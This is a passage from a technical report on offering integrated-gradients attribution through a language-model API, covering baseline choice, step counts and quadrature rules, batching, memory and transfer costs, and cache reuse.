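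Callers also need to read the scalar target at the baseline, F(x′). Without it, they can't compute the completeness gap or know how large a change the scores should add up to. According to Google Cloud's *improving explanations* page, its explanation service already returns the output at both the input and the baseline with each attribution, and users should consider changing their settings if the approximation error exceeds 0.05.

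But reading F(x′) under the path's settings isn't always enough. In the example with the test result, the scores summed to 0.00265 and the adjusted difference was 0.00264, so the completeness check passed. Achara and colleagues noticed the problem only because they had also run the baseline prompt normally. When a server has altered a prompt to make it fit, the caller needs both the output under the path's settings and the output from a normal run.

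Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output, F(x′), is close to zero, so that the scores explain the model's output itself and not just its difference from F(x′). Sinha Roy and Kundu checked this for one model, using inputs made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens. With a single token, the outputs were 1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding. With 100 tokens, they were 0.07 and 1.12, so they prefer the mask.

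Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject this rule. Their main example is a model that finds objects in photographs and gives the coordinates of a box around each one. Even for a completely black image, the model returns boxes and nonzero class scores. They argue that one should choose the baseline by its input alone, accept whatever output it produces, and explain the difference between that output and the output for the input being studied. They allow any reasonable baseline input, as long as it is reported. For layers inside the model, they want the baseline activation to come from an actual input, and they criticise a method that uses zeros there because nobody knows which image would produce them.

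For language models, Cui and Fan are mostly right about the output. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of zero has no special meaning. Almost any unrelated baseline gives one particular token out of 100,000 a probability near zero, so the test is too easy to pass. The rule is most useful when the target is the difference between two logits, because zero then means that both answers are equally likely at the baseline.

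Their proposal to judge results by the completeness gap, instead of by tests that remove parts of the input, is less convincing. The gap shows whether the integral is accurate, but two baselines can have a gap of zero and still give very different scores. Their experiments also use only vision models, so they don't show which baseline works best for text.

### Which baseline works best?

Bastings and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they knew which words mattered. They added new tokens to the vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real training texts, and made the label depend only on these tokens. The label was set by a single token, by a token that counted only when another was present, or by the order of two tokens. They tested each of these three rules on three datasets, giving nine combinations. Models trained on both the original and modified texts got at least 99.7 per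 cent of the purely synthetic test texts right, compared with 50 per cent for models trained without the modified texts. A good attribution should therefore rank the inserted tokens highest.

For integrated gradients, they tested each of two baselines with 100 and 1,000 path points, and with both the logit and the probability as the target. They also reported results for padding. The figures below are the share of inserted tokens that the method ranked at the top with 100 path points, averaged over the nine combinations. The second model is an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

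| Baseline | BERT, logit | BERT, probability | LSTM, logit | LSTM, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Mask (BERT) or unknown token (LSTM) | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Padding | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.82 | incomplete |

With BERT and logits, the mask beat the zero vector in seven combinations and tied in two, but this advantage disappeared with probabilities. On the LSTM, the zero vector did slightly better than the other baselines. Using ten times as many path points hardly changed the results, so more computation can't fix a poor baseline.

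On BERT, integrated gradients with the zero vector as baseline gave the same results as gradient times input in all nine combinations. This could be because BERT normalises its embeddings before the first layer. If Bastings and colleagues scaled the vectors that enter this step, the gradient at αx would be almost exactly 1/α times the gradient at x. Averaging over the path would then multiply every token's score by the same factor and leave the token ranking unchanged.

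Ranking tokens by the length of the gradient vector at the real input found 98 per cent of the inserted tokens in BERT. This method needs no baseline and only read-only access. Its scores have no signs and don't add up to a change in the output, but it found this sort of shortcut far better than integrated gradients did with any baseline.

Enguehard compared mask and padding baselines on three models and three sets of reviews. The table shows the comprehensiveness of plain integrated gradients with each baseline, padding first and mask second.

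| Dataset | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.35 |
| IMDB | 0.19 → 0.53 | 0.17 → 0.44 | 0.12 → 0.30 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.21 → 0.34 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 0.20 → 0.31 |

The mask baseline scored better in every test, often by a factor of two or more. The comprehensiveness of gradient times input, which uses no baseline, hardly differed between the two sets of results, so the comparison seems fair. However, its log-odds scores for BERT differed by roughly a factor of two, which suggests that something else had changed in that test. Sequential integrated gradients was much less sensitive to the choice of baseline.

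Aghababaei and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They tested four baselines on a version of RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses agency, the pursuit of goals. They used about 4,700 tweets and sentences from four datasets, with 300 path points. The mask was consistently the worst on comprehensiveness, while zeros, padding and the mean embedding were about equal. The differences were small, though they report that the mask's disadvantage was statistically significant. But the mask had the smallest completeness gap, closely followed by zeros. They chose zeros, which did well on both measures and usually gave the model output closest to zero.

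On RoBERTa, the mask was clearly better than padding in one study and slightly worse in the other. Enguehard's models choose between positive and negative, while the agency model gives a score on a scale. Aghababaei and colleagues also rank words by the absolute size of their attribution. Either difference could affect the results, and neither study separates them. All three comparisons use small classifiers, so they provide little evidence about which baseline to use for a current chat model.

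### Could a provider fix one default?

A provider could fix one baseline, such as the zero vector, for every attribution. Requests would then need only a prompt and a scalar target. Two auditors who sent the same request would get the same scores, and neither could pick a baseline because it made the model look good. If the server also built the path, it would never have to accept a vector from the caller.

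Even with a fixed baseline, results are not fully comparable. In Sinha Roy and Kundu's measurements, the output for a row of mask tokens fell almost to zero as the row grew longer. The same default would therefore explain a different part of the output for a short prompt than for a long one. The difference could be even larger between two models, since the same token can affect them quite differently.

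The experiments also don't identify a baseline that an API could safely fix for every caller. The mask was best for BERT with logits, zeros were slightly better for the LSTM, and the studies of RoBERTa disagree. For decoders, zeros are the simplest default, but they had the largest completeness gaps in Achara and colleagues' tests. Callers also need to be able to change the baseline to check whether a surprising score depends on it.

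If an API allows only one default baseline, users can't investigate some questions. Someone who wants to know why a model treats two job applicants differently needs to use one application as the baseline for the other. With a blank baseline, most of the attribution may go to words that the two applications share. Running both applications against the blank and subtracting the scores would give the right total difference. But the gradients would come from two paths through nearly empty prompts instead of the path between the applications, so the difference could be divided among the words in another way.

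Google Cloud's service lets users choose the baseline. According to *inputBaselines property*, a page of its client documentation, the service chooses one if the user gives none and averages the attributions if the user gives several. Users of custom-trained models can also override the baseline for a single request. Customers trained these models themselves, so there is less to keep secret than with a closed chat model. But a closed provider could accept token ids for each position without disclosing anything about its embeddings, and this would be enough to allow counterfactual prompts. If every response also included the baseline and the model's output for it, auditors could still compare their results.

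## How many backward passes does one attribution take?

For one target and one baseline, plain integrated gradients takes one forward and one backward pass for each point on the path. Captum uses 50 points by default, which means 50 backward passes. Some variants multiply this number by the number of layers or tokens, and a difficult input can need far more than 50 points.

### Counting the passes

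Let n be the number of prompt tokens, T the number of output tokens that the caller explains separately, L the number of layers and B the number of baselines. The last two columns give the counts for a 200-token prompt, one output token, 80 layers, one baseline and m = 50.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Example: forward | Example: backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Bm | TBm | 50 | 50 |
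| Layer integrated gradients, one layer | Bm + B + 1 | TBm | 52 | 50 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | Bm + B + 1 | TBm | 52 | 50 |
| EAP-IG, overwriting activations in every layer | LBm + B + 1 | LTBm | 4,002 | 4,000 |
| Sequential integrated gradients | nBm | nTBm | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The B + 1 extra forward passes read the activations on the real prompt and on each baseline. The completeness check can add one or two forward passes, depending on whether the path points include its endpoints. Conductance and DIG take as many backward passes as plain integrated gradients for the same number of points.

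The factor L arises because the activation version has to interpolate each layer separately, as Mueller and colleagues explain. Treating attention and MLPs as separate layers requires even more runs. With the embeddings, that makes 161 sets of 50 backward passes, or 8,050 in total. Everything below the overwritten layer is the same as on the real prompt, so a server that stored those results could start each run at the overwritten layer and end the backward pass there, which would save about half the computation on average.

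If the baseline is a token, 201 forward passes give the same token scores as the sequential method's 10,000 passes.

A caller can attribute the summed log-probability of T output tokens in m backward passes instead of T times as many, because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, can't use this shortcut because they take the absolute value of every score before adding over the answer's tokens. Their approach would take 5,000 backward passes for a 100-token answer and 50 path points. It needs only one forward pass per path point, since a decoder computes the logits for all positions of a given text at once. The server can start all T backward passes from that forward pass if it keeps the intermediate results in memory.

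Expected gradients avoids most of the factor B because each sample takes only one gradient. In their main study, Achara and colleagues used 512 samples per question for one model. A 50-point path from each of the 256 references would have taken 12,800 gradients per question. For the other model they used 3,072 samples per question, or about 307,000 gradients for 100 questions.

### How many steps do researchers use?

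Sundararajan and colleagues, who did not test transformers, report that 20 to 300 path points are usually enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5 per cent of the change in the output. They used 100 to 1,000 for their translation network, which was highly nonlinear.

Researchers looking for circuits use far fewer steps. Hanna and colleagues tried nine step counts from 2 to 50 on three tasks. With two steps, the circuit for completing a range of years was unfaithful, but every higher count worked about equally well. They chose five to leave a margin, and Li and Subramani still used five in 2026.

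Wang and Atanasova needed many more steps for chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested nine step counts from 100 to 1,500, using the end-of-sequence token's embedding as the baseline. For Falcon, Llama and Mistral, the completeness gap hardly changed beyond 500 steps. Qwen's gap was more erratic and took longer to settle, so they used 1,000.

The largest count comes from Achara and colleagues, who attributed a model's uncertainty about one question relative to 128 other questions. They used 512 points for 123 of these references and 2,048 for the remaining five:

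$$123 \times 512 + 5 \times 2{,}048 = 73{,}216$$

Using 2,048 points for every reference would have taken 262,144 gradients. The smaller total, which excludes earlier and diagnostic runs, was enough to reduce the average gap to 0.004 and the largest to 0.025, for a quantity that ranges from 0 to 1.

| Source | Baseline | Purpose | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | paired prompt | rank connections | 5 |
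| *LIG* | another token's activation, among others | trace influence within a layer of BERT | 32 |
| Captum | chosen by the caller | general use | 50 (default) |
| Sundararajan and colleagues | mostly black image or zero vector | sum within 5 per cent | 20–300; translation 100–1,000 |
| Wang and Atanasova | end-of-sequence token | find the five most important words | 500 or 1,000 |
| Achara and colleagues | 128 training prompts | accurate values for every reference | 512 or 2,048 |

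Much of the difference arises because an error can change a sum without changing a ranking. If three components have scores of 5, 2 and 1, and a coarse calculation makes each 30 per cent too large, their order stays the same but the sum is off by 30 per cent. When Achara and colleagues repeated their first, randomly sampled calculations with a different number of samples, the order of the tokens hardly changed (median rank correlation 0.995), but the attribution vectors differed by 16 per cent and the sums missed the true change by more than the tolerance. Hanna and colleagues likewise conclude that EAP-IG doesn't need an accurate integral, and that their paired prompts may need fewer steps than a zero baseline.

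Wang and Atanasova also needed only a ranking, so they may have used more steps than necessary. They gave each model the five highest-scoring words and asked it to revise its explanation of its own answer. They used the completeness gap to choose the step count, and did not report how many steps it took for the top five words to stop changing. The extra accuracy had little visible benefit. After revision, 36.3 per cent of the explanations failed to mention an inserted word that had changed the answer, compared with 36.0 per cent using attention weights, which need no backward pass, and 37.2 per cent when the model named the important words itself. Attributing all 5,664 of the test's altered questions for Qwen at 1,000 steps each would take about 5.7 million backward passes, or more if the answers have several tokens.

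The sum sometimes settles before the order, though. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) splits an image model's output among the paths through its network. The sum was within 1 per cent after 8 steps. The paper uses 64, by which point the lists of largest contributors had mostly settled.

### Why no fixed number suits every input

Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, measured the completeness gap for two sizes of BERT and RoBERTa on three text-classification datasets, with 100 texts from each. For the larger BERT on news articles, the gap was within 5 per cent for more than 60 of the 100 texts by 100 steps, and for 98 by 1,000 steps. In each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, 95 to 100 texts were within 5 per cent by 1,000 steps. A fixed count of 1,000 is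 therefore about ten times what most of the news articles need, but too few for two of them. For a few texts, the gap exceeded 700 per cent even at 5,000 steps.

More steps didn't always help, and for some texts the gap rose and fell as the count increased. Makino and colleagues' explanation is that the gradient is close to zero along most of the path and large only over a short stretch, which is in a different place for each text. If that stretch is at α = 0.15, a ten-step calculation takes gradients at 0.1 and 0.2 and misses it. In one of their examples, 270 steps missed a spike that 870 steps caught.

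Suppose the output rises by 1 within a stretch that covers 0.2 per cent of the path, and is flat elsewhere. The gradient there is 500. With 100 evenly spaced points, the chance that one lands on the stretch is one in five. If one does, the total is 500/100 = 5, which is 400 per cent too high; otherwise it is 0. With 1,000 points, two normally land on the stretch and the total is 1, which is correct.

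A single spike probably doesn't explain the worst cases, because it would have to be narrower than about a 40,000th of the path to cause a 700 per cent error at 5,000 steps. Makino and colleagues suspect that the gradients swing between positive and negative, so that large contributions should cancel but a coarse sum misses some of them. The total change may instead have been small, which would inflate the percentage because they divide the gap by it.

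In the texts inspected, most words' scores hardly changed with the number of steps, but a few changed a lot. Missing a spike in the gradient can therefore change which words seem important.

Their count of texts that converge by 100 steps is probably somewhat too high, because they record the first step count at which the gap is within 5 per cent. A gap that fluctuates can fall within that range by chance and then leave it again.

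### Quadrature rules

A quadrature rule determines where to take the gradients and how much weight each one gets. The total attribution depends on the gradients only through g(α), the rate at which the output changes along the path. The caller computes g(α) by multiplying each component i of the gradient by x_i − x′_i and adding up the results. By completeness, the integral of g from 0 to 1 is F(x) − F(x′). *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) shows that the completeness gap is exactly the error of the quadrature rule on this integral.

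The simplest rules divide the path into m equal intervals. The left rule takes the gradient at the start of each interval and the right rule at the end, as in the formula of Sundararajan and colleagues. Singhi and Swain (2024), in *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation*, derive an approximate bound for the left rule. For equal intervals, it comes to

$$|\text{error}| \lesssim \frac{1}{2m}\times\text{average of } |g'(\alpha)|$$

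Doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound.

The midpoint rule takes the gradient in the middle of each interval, and the trapezoid rule averages the gradients at the two ends. If g is smooth and its second derivative is at most M in absolute value, the error is at most M/(24m²) for the midpoint rule and M/(12m²) for the trapezoid rule, so doubling m divides both bounds by four. The trapezoid rule needs m + 1 gradients, one more than the other rules.

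Gauss-Legendre, Captum's default, places its points closer together near the ends of the path. With m points, it is exact for any polynomial g up to degree 2m − 1.

The table compares the rules on two functions of a single number e that moves from 0 to 1. The first is e³, whose gradient grows smoothly. The second is the normalisation function from earlier, e/√(e² + ε) with ε = 10⁻⁶, which rises almost entirely at the start of the path. The correct score is 1 in every column.

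| Rule | e³, m = 10 | e³, m = 20 | Normalisation, m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.855 | 0.926 | 20.0 |
| Right | 1.155 | 1.076 | 0.003 |
| Midpoint | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.02 |
| Trapezoid | 1.005 | 1.001 | 10.0 |
| Gauss-Legendre | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.08 |

On the smooth function, even the midpoint and trapezoid rules are accurate enough with ten steps. On the second function, the left and trapezoid rules give far too much weight to the huge gradient at α = 0, while the right and midpoint rules miss the spike. Gauss-Legendre does well because its first point, at α = 0.0006, is inside the spike. In the middle of the path, its points are about one and a half times as far apart as evenly spaced ones, so it is more likely to miss a spike there. This may be why Makino and colleagues found evenly spaced points consistently better than Gauss-Legendre.

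With only five steps, even the choice between a left and a right Riemann sum can matter. Hanna and colleagues' formula includes the gradient at the real prompt but not at the corrupted one, and Li and Subramani's does the reverse. The resulting average gradients differ by a fifth of the difference between the gradients at the two prompts.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) compared some of the rules with exact integrated gradients, which it could compute because its image networks consist of linear pieces. The trapezoid rule needed 20 to 40 per cent fewer samples on average than the left rule to come within 5 per cent of the exact result, but for every model it was less accurate than the left and right rules on some images. The gradient in these networks jumps between pieces, so the m² bounds don't apply. *IGU-LoRA* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to a model's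 weights, explicitly assumes a twice-differentiable gradient when it uses the trapezoid bound. Many current language models have smooth activation functions, but the faster rate only helps once the points are close enough together to follow the sharpest bends in the gradient.

Some methods place more points where the gradient changes quickly. Singhi and Swain choose the positions that minimise their error bound and report that this reduces computation by up to a factor of four. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also concentrates its points, but reports that this mainly helps its own variant and makes little difference to ordinary integrated gradients.

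### Doubling the step count until the gap is small

Makino and colleagues recommend raising the step count separately for each input until the error is small enough. With the trapezoid rule, this can work as follows:

1. Divide the path into 32 equal intervals and request the gradient and the scalar target at all 33 points, including both ends.
2. Compute the attributions and the completeness gap.
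3. Double the number of intervals and request the gradients at the new points, which lie halfway between the old ones.
4. Stop when the gap is small and the last doubling hardly changed the attributions. If this hasn't happened by a set maximum, report that the calculation did not converge.

Doubling the number of intervals repeatedly from 32 to 512 takes 513 gradients in total, the same as starting with 512, because the caller reuses every earlier gradient. Gauss-Legendre points don't coincide when their number doubles, so the caller can't reuse gradients, and the same sequence would take 32 + 64 + 128 + 256 + 512 = 992.

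The second condition in step 4 is necessary because a small gap doesn't guarantee a correct split. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains forecasts from Earth-system models, checks both the gap and the correlation between the attributions at m and 2m steps. Achara and colleagues require two calculations with different step counts to differ by at most 10 per cent. When they use several references, they check each one before averaging, since errors with opposite signs could otherwise cancel.

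A tolerance of 5 per cent of F(x) − F(x′) for the gap is too strict when the output hardly changes, because the calculation may never meet it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) avoids this by adding up the gaps over many inputs and dividing by the total change. This is useful for judging a method but not for deciding when to stop on a single prompt. A fixed limit can be too lenient. In one of Achara and colleagues' cases, the whole change was 0.0026, so a gap of 0.01, which they accept as an average, would be almost four times that. For a single prompt, comparing the gap with the smallest token score the caller wants to interpret makes more sense.

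Rounding also limits how small the gap can get. If the server returns logits in bfloat16, a caller with a tolerance of 0.01 could keep doubling the number of steps without ever reaching it. Achara and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic for their densest calculations. An earlier run on Llama in FP16, another 16-bit format, had produced non-finite values.

For this procedure, the API must return the gradient at each path point, or at least a separate sum for each batch of new points. It should also return the scalar target at every point, which the forward pass has already computed. The caller can then check whether the integral of g over each interval equals the change in the target between its two ends, as it must. In Makino and colleagues' example of a spike at α = 0.15, the gradients at 0.1 and 0.2 are near zero but the target differs between them, so the error must be in that interval.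 Dividing that interval into ten takes nine new gradients, whereas dividing every interval this way would take 90. By checking intervals separately, the caller can also detect a missed rise in one and a missed fall in another, which would cancel in the overall gap.

If the server returns only finished attributions, it should at least include the step count, the rule and the target at both ends. The caller can then still compute the gap, but has to rerun the whole path to reduce it.

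### What this means for quotas

Attribution quickly uses up a quota that counts every gradient as a call. With 1,000 calls a day, a caller could compute 20 attributions at 50 steps, but only one at the 1,000 steps that Wang and Atanasova used for Qwen. Scoring all 80 layers in the earlier example would take four days, and Achara and colleagues' calculation for a single question would take 73 days. Running the passes in parallel would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the number of gradients.

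Per-call pricing also encourages callers to use too few steps on the inputs that need the most. They can't budget for those inputs in advance, because they only learn how many steps are needed during the calculation. Choosing the number of steps adaptively for each input would reduce the average number of gradients. Suppose that, of 100 news articles like those in Makino and colleagues' test, 60 stop at 128 steps, 38 at 1,024 and two at a maximum of 4,096. The total is about 55,000 gradients, compared with 102,400 if every article gets 1,024 steps.

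A price per token processed would follow the computation more closely than a price per call, since a path point on a long prompt takes more computation than one on a short prompt. Achara and colleagues' question had 205 text tokens, so its 73,216 path points amount to about 15 million tokens. Callers would need to set a maximum for each request, and the API should return the partial result when it reaches that maximum. A flat price for each finished attribution would be simpler for callers, but the provider would pay for the difficult inputs and would have a reason to keep the step count low.

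## Can the points on a path be batched, and where should the loop run?

For ordinary integrated gradients, all the path points can go into one batch, because each is a blend of the input and the baseline and none depends on an earlier gradient. The loop over the points can run on the caller's machine or on the server. If it runs on the caller's machine and the prompt is long, sending and receiving vectors may take longer than the server's computation.

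### Which paths allow batching

A caller who has the input x, the baseline x′ and a list of α values can compute every point on the straight line before requesting the first gradient. Layer integrated gradients works the same way after the two forward passes that read the layer's activations. Doubling the step count until the gap is small takes a few batches in sequence, because the caller decides after each one whether to continue. The first batch has 33 points and the next four have 32, 64, 128 and 256.

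Discretized integrated gradients needs a search before the first gradient, but the search never runs the model, so the gradients can still be computed in one batch. In Sanyal and Ren's version, each anchor depends on the previous anchor for the same word, but the searches for different words can run in parallel. Sinha Roy and Kundu start each search from a point on the straight line, so even the searches for a single word can run in parallel.

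The search also takes little compute. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 50 path points, embeddings of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000, comparing every point with every embedding takes about 8 × 10¹³ operations. Running a 70-billion-parameter model forwards and backwards on the same points takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, so the search adds less than 1 per cent.

Some methods use gradients to choose the path itself, and these can't compute all their points in advance. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, start at the input and pick a reference example that the model assigns to a different class. They then move the input step by step so that the model's internal representation of it becomes more like the reference's:

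$$p_{s+1} = p_s - \eta\,\frac{g_s}{\lVert g_s\rVert}, \qquad g_s = \nabla_{p_s}\lVert R(p_s) - R(r)\rVert$$

Here p₀ is the input, r is the reference, R is the activation in the model's second-to-last layer, and η is the step size. The last point becomes the baseline. Since p₂ depends on the gradient at p₁, the server has to finish each step before starting the next. Zhuo and Ge used 500 steps for photographs and 1,000 for short questions.

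The method needs a second gradient at each point, the gradient of the scalar target. The server can compute it during the search, or store the path and compute all the second gradients in one batch afterwards. Zhuo and Ge also average over about ten references, so they need about 20 times as many gradients as other path methods. The references don't depend on one another, so they can share a batch. Even so, the running time was 10 to 20 times that of ordinary integrated gradients.

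A caller could search for the baseline in sequence and then batch the points on a straight line from it, which would be faster than the full method and may keep much of its benefit. On images of faulty semiconductor wafers, Zhuo and Ge measured how well the attributions matched areas marked by experts, where 1 is a perfect match. A straight line from a black image scored 0.732, a straight line from the searched baseline scored 0.845, and the full method, which also searches for the path, scored 0.849. The searched path helped more on a test that adds the highest-scoring pixels back first, scoring 0.898 against 0.842 for the straight line from the same baseline. These tests used image models and one small question classifier, so the benefit for a large language model is unknown.

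### How Captum batches a path

By default, Captum joins all the path points along the batch dimension, the axis that normally separates examples. For the 1,000-token prompt, this gives an array of 50 × 1,000 × 8,192 numbers. Captum repeats the scalar target and any other array the model needs, such as the attention mask, once for each point. It then requests all the gradients together and combines them with the usual formula.

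A backward pass has to start from a single number, and this batch has 50 scalar targets, one for each point. Starting from their sum solves the problem:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p_k}\sum_j F(p_j) = \nabla F(p_k)$$

Only the kth term depends on pₖ, so each point gets its own gradient. The server still does the work of 50 backward passes, but can do it in parallel.

Batching the points requires the rows of the batch to be independent. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the same argument for a method that divides a token's probability among the model's layers. Each row in that method is a single activation that goes straight to the model's final normalisation and output table. Nguyen warns that the argument would fail if the rows went through the full model, because attention would mix different tokens. Captum avoids this problem because each of its rows is a whole prompt, and attention mixes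 tokens within a row but not between rows.

A server can still break this independence by accident. If it packs several path points into one long sequence to save space, it has to block attention between them. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks, skip tokens when a subnetwork is full, so one path point could change the result for another.

### Memory limits the size of the batch

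The forward pass has to keep many of its activations in memory until the backward pass has used them. If each layer keeps ten vectors of 8,192 16-bit numbers per token (the actual count depends on the architecture and the software), one path point with 1,000 tokens takes 164 MB per layer, or 13 GB for 80 layers. Fifty points in one batch take 655 GB, which is more than the combined memory of eight 80 GB GPUs, even without the model's weights.

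In *Gradient memory Issue*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user ran out of memory on a 16 GB GPU while computing integrated gradients. The reply pointed to Captum's default of 50 points in one batch and suggested either using fewer steps or setting internal_batch_size. Fewer steps would make the integral less accurate. Setting internal_batch_size only splits the batch into chunks that run one after another, so the result is the same apart from rounding. With a value of 10, Captum would process the 50 points in five chunks. In the example above, two chunks of 25 would fit on the eight GPUs, since each chunk would need 328 GB for activations in addition to the 140 GB of weights.

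Splitting the points into chunks probably adds little time on long prompts, which are the ones that need it. Batching saves time mainly because the GPU has to read the model's weights on every pass, and a batch lets it read them once for several points. With a 1,000-token prompt, a single point is probably enough to keep the GPU busy. With a 20-token prompt, all 50 points together contain only 1,000 tokens, so they can run in about the time of one long prompt and usually fit in memory.

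A server can save more memory by storing only each layer's input and recomputing the layer's other activations when the backward pass reaches it. This reduces storage to about 1.3 GB per point, or 66 GB for all 50, plus working space for one layer at a time. The recomputation adds roughly one forward pass per point, which increases the total computation by about half.

The logits can also take a lot of memory. Nguyen splits his batches because each row has about 128,000 logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. In the running example, with a vocabulary of 100,000, 16-bit logits at all 1,000 positions would take 200 MB per path point. If the scalar target uses only the next token after the prompt, the server can skip the logits at the other 999 positions.

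### What it costs to send the points

In 16-bit numbers, one path point takes

$$1{,}000 \times 8{,}192 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 16.4\ \text{MB}$$

so 50 points take 819 MB. A caller who runs the loop locally sends all of this and receives gradients of the same size. At 60 MB per second, the transfer takes nearly 14 seconds each way. For comparison, eight GPUs that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish the forward and backward passes in about 4 seconds.

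If the loop runs on the server, the caller sends only the prompt and a description of the baseline, which take a few kilobytes if both consist of token ids. The server computes the path points, adds up the gradients and returns one attribution for each number in the embeddings. If it also sums the attributions within each token, it returns only 1,000 numbers, one per token.

| Where the loop runs | Caller sends | Caller receives | Transfer time at 60 MB/s |
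|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's machine | 819 MB | 819 MB | 27 s |
| Server, one score per embedding number | a few kB | 16.4 MB | 0.3 s |
| Server, one score per token at each path point | a few kB | 200 kB | under 0.01 s |
| Server, one score per token | a few kB | 4 kB | negligible |

(The last two rows assume 32-bit scores.) The third row is particularly useful. On a straight path, x − x′ is the same at every point, so the server can multiply each gradient by it and sum the result within each token. The server then returns 50 lists of one score per token, which take up about a four-thousandth as much data as 50 full gradients. They are enough to try different quadrature rules or check each interval for a missed spike.

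Denser paths make a local loop impractical. Achara and colleagues used 73,216 path points for a question with 205 text tokens. At 8,192 numbers per token, a local loop would have to send about 246 GB and receive the same amount, which would take more than an hour each way.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared the two arrangements by testing NDIF against Petals, a system that spreads a model's layers over many volunteers' machines. They ran private copies of both on a server with one GPU, over a link of about 60 MB per second. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference. NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching, which needs no gradients. With Petals, the client had to download the activations at a layer, change them and send them back, whereas NDIF made the change on the server and returned only the final measure, such as a difference between two logits.

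This supports running the loop on the server, although the experiment didn't include a backward pass. A local loop for integrated gradients would transfer vectors for every path point, so the delay in seconds could be much larger than for a single patching run.

Separate requests also add delay, however little data they carry. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests on models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters, patching through NDIF took about 0.3 to 0.9 seconds longer than running the same experiment directly on a GPU machine. If every path point were a separate request, a 50-point path could take 15 to 43 seconds longer. A 1,000-step search, like the one for short questions in *IG²*, would take about 5 to 14 minutes longer.

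NNsight, the library that sends experiments to NDIF, can put several forward passes into one request, called a session. Later passes can use earlier results without a round trip to the caller, which avoids the repeated delay even when each point depends on the previous gradient.

But one long request can hold up other users. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, users of the same model take turns, and combining their requests in one forward pass was planned but not yet implemented. A server that processes a path in chunks could run other requests between chunks.

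### Restarting at the overwritten layer

Captum's layer version of integrated gradients runs the model from the original input at every path point. If a caller uses this method to overwrite the output of layer 60 in an 80-layer model, with 50 path points, the server computes the first 60 layers 50 times and gets the same result each time.

The server could store what it needs from one run and start each path point at layer 61. The forward passes would then take 50 × 20 = 1,000 layer computations instead of 4,000. The backward passes take 1,000 either way, because they can stop at the overwritten activations. The total would fall from 5,000 to 2,000, not counting the one full run that both approaches need to read the layer's activations.

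What the server must store depends on what the caller overwrites. If the caller overwrites the whole residual stream, the path point contains everything the next layer reads from earlier layers. If the caller overwrites only an MLP's output, the server must also store the rest of the stream, to which the model adds that output. Some architectures pass early activations directly to much later layers, and the server would have to store those too.

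Restarting is valid only if everything before the restart point is identical at all path points. This holds for layer integrated gradients, for AtP-IG and for the version of EAP-IG that overwrites one layer at a time. It doesn't hold for ordinary integrated gradients, Conductance or the version of EAP-IG that blends embeddings, because a change in the embeddings can affect every layer.

### Reusing cached keys and values

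A decoder can also skip processing part of the prompt. In each attention layer, the model computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which later tokens use to read information from it. Servers normally cache these vectors while generating text so they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new token.

The same cache can speed up a path. Each token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so if the baseline and the input have the same first 800 tokens, the activations at those positions are the same at every point on the path. The server can compute their keys and values once and reuse them.

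Suppose these 800 tokens are the operator's instructions and the caller wants to score only a 200-token user message. The model then processes 200 positions per path point instead of 1,000, which takes about a fifth of the computation. The reduction in attention computation is smaller, because the new positions still read the cached keys and values. Even a caller who runs the loop locally benefits, because each point shrinks from 16.4 to 3.3 MB.

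The caller loses no scores this way, because the first 800 tokens don't change and their scores would be zero anyway. Scores for components inside the model are also zero at those positions, since their activations there don't change either. The backward pass can treat the cached vectors as constants because they don't depend on any of the changed tokens.

The cache is valid only up to the first position that changes. If two job applications differ in one name near the beginning, most of the later tokens are identical, but they can attend to the name, so their activations may change at every path point. A blank baseline that replaces the whole prompt leaves nothing to reuse. This method doesn't work for BERT either, because its tokens also attend to later ones.

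For a path inside the model, the server has to compare activations instead of tokens to decide what it can reuse from the cache. Above the chosen layer, it can reuse the cache only for positions before the first position whose activation changes along the path.

The server should use the same cached vectors for F(x), F(x′) and the path points. If the server normally compresses its cache, mixing compressed and uncompressed runs could create a completeness gap that more steps wouldn't remove.

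Both savings can apply to the same request. If the caller overwrites layer 60 and the first 800 positions don't change, each forward pass covers a quarter of the layers and a fifth of the positions, or about a twentieth of the original computation.

### What a batched request must contain

For the server to run the loop, the request has to describe the whole path:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Input | token ids of the real prompt |
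| Baseline | token ids, a named option such as zeros, or a vector |
| Location of the path | embeddings, or the input or output of a named layer |
| Path points | α values and their weights, or a list of vectors |
| Scalar target | for example, one logit or the difference between two, and the token position |
| Location of the gradients | the overwritten vectors, or a list of components |
| Form of the result | a score per number or per token, for the whole path or for each point |
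| Target values | whether to return F at every path point as well as at both ends |
| Precision | for example, 16-bit or 32-bit |

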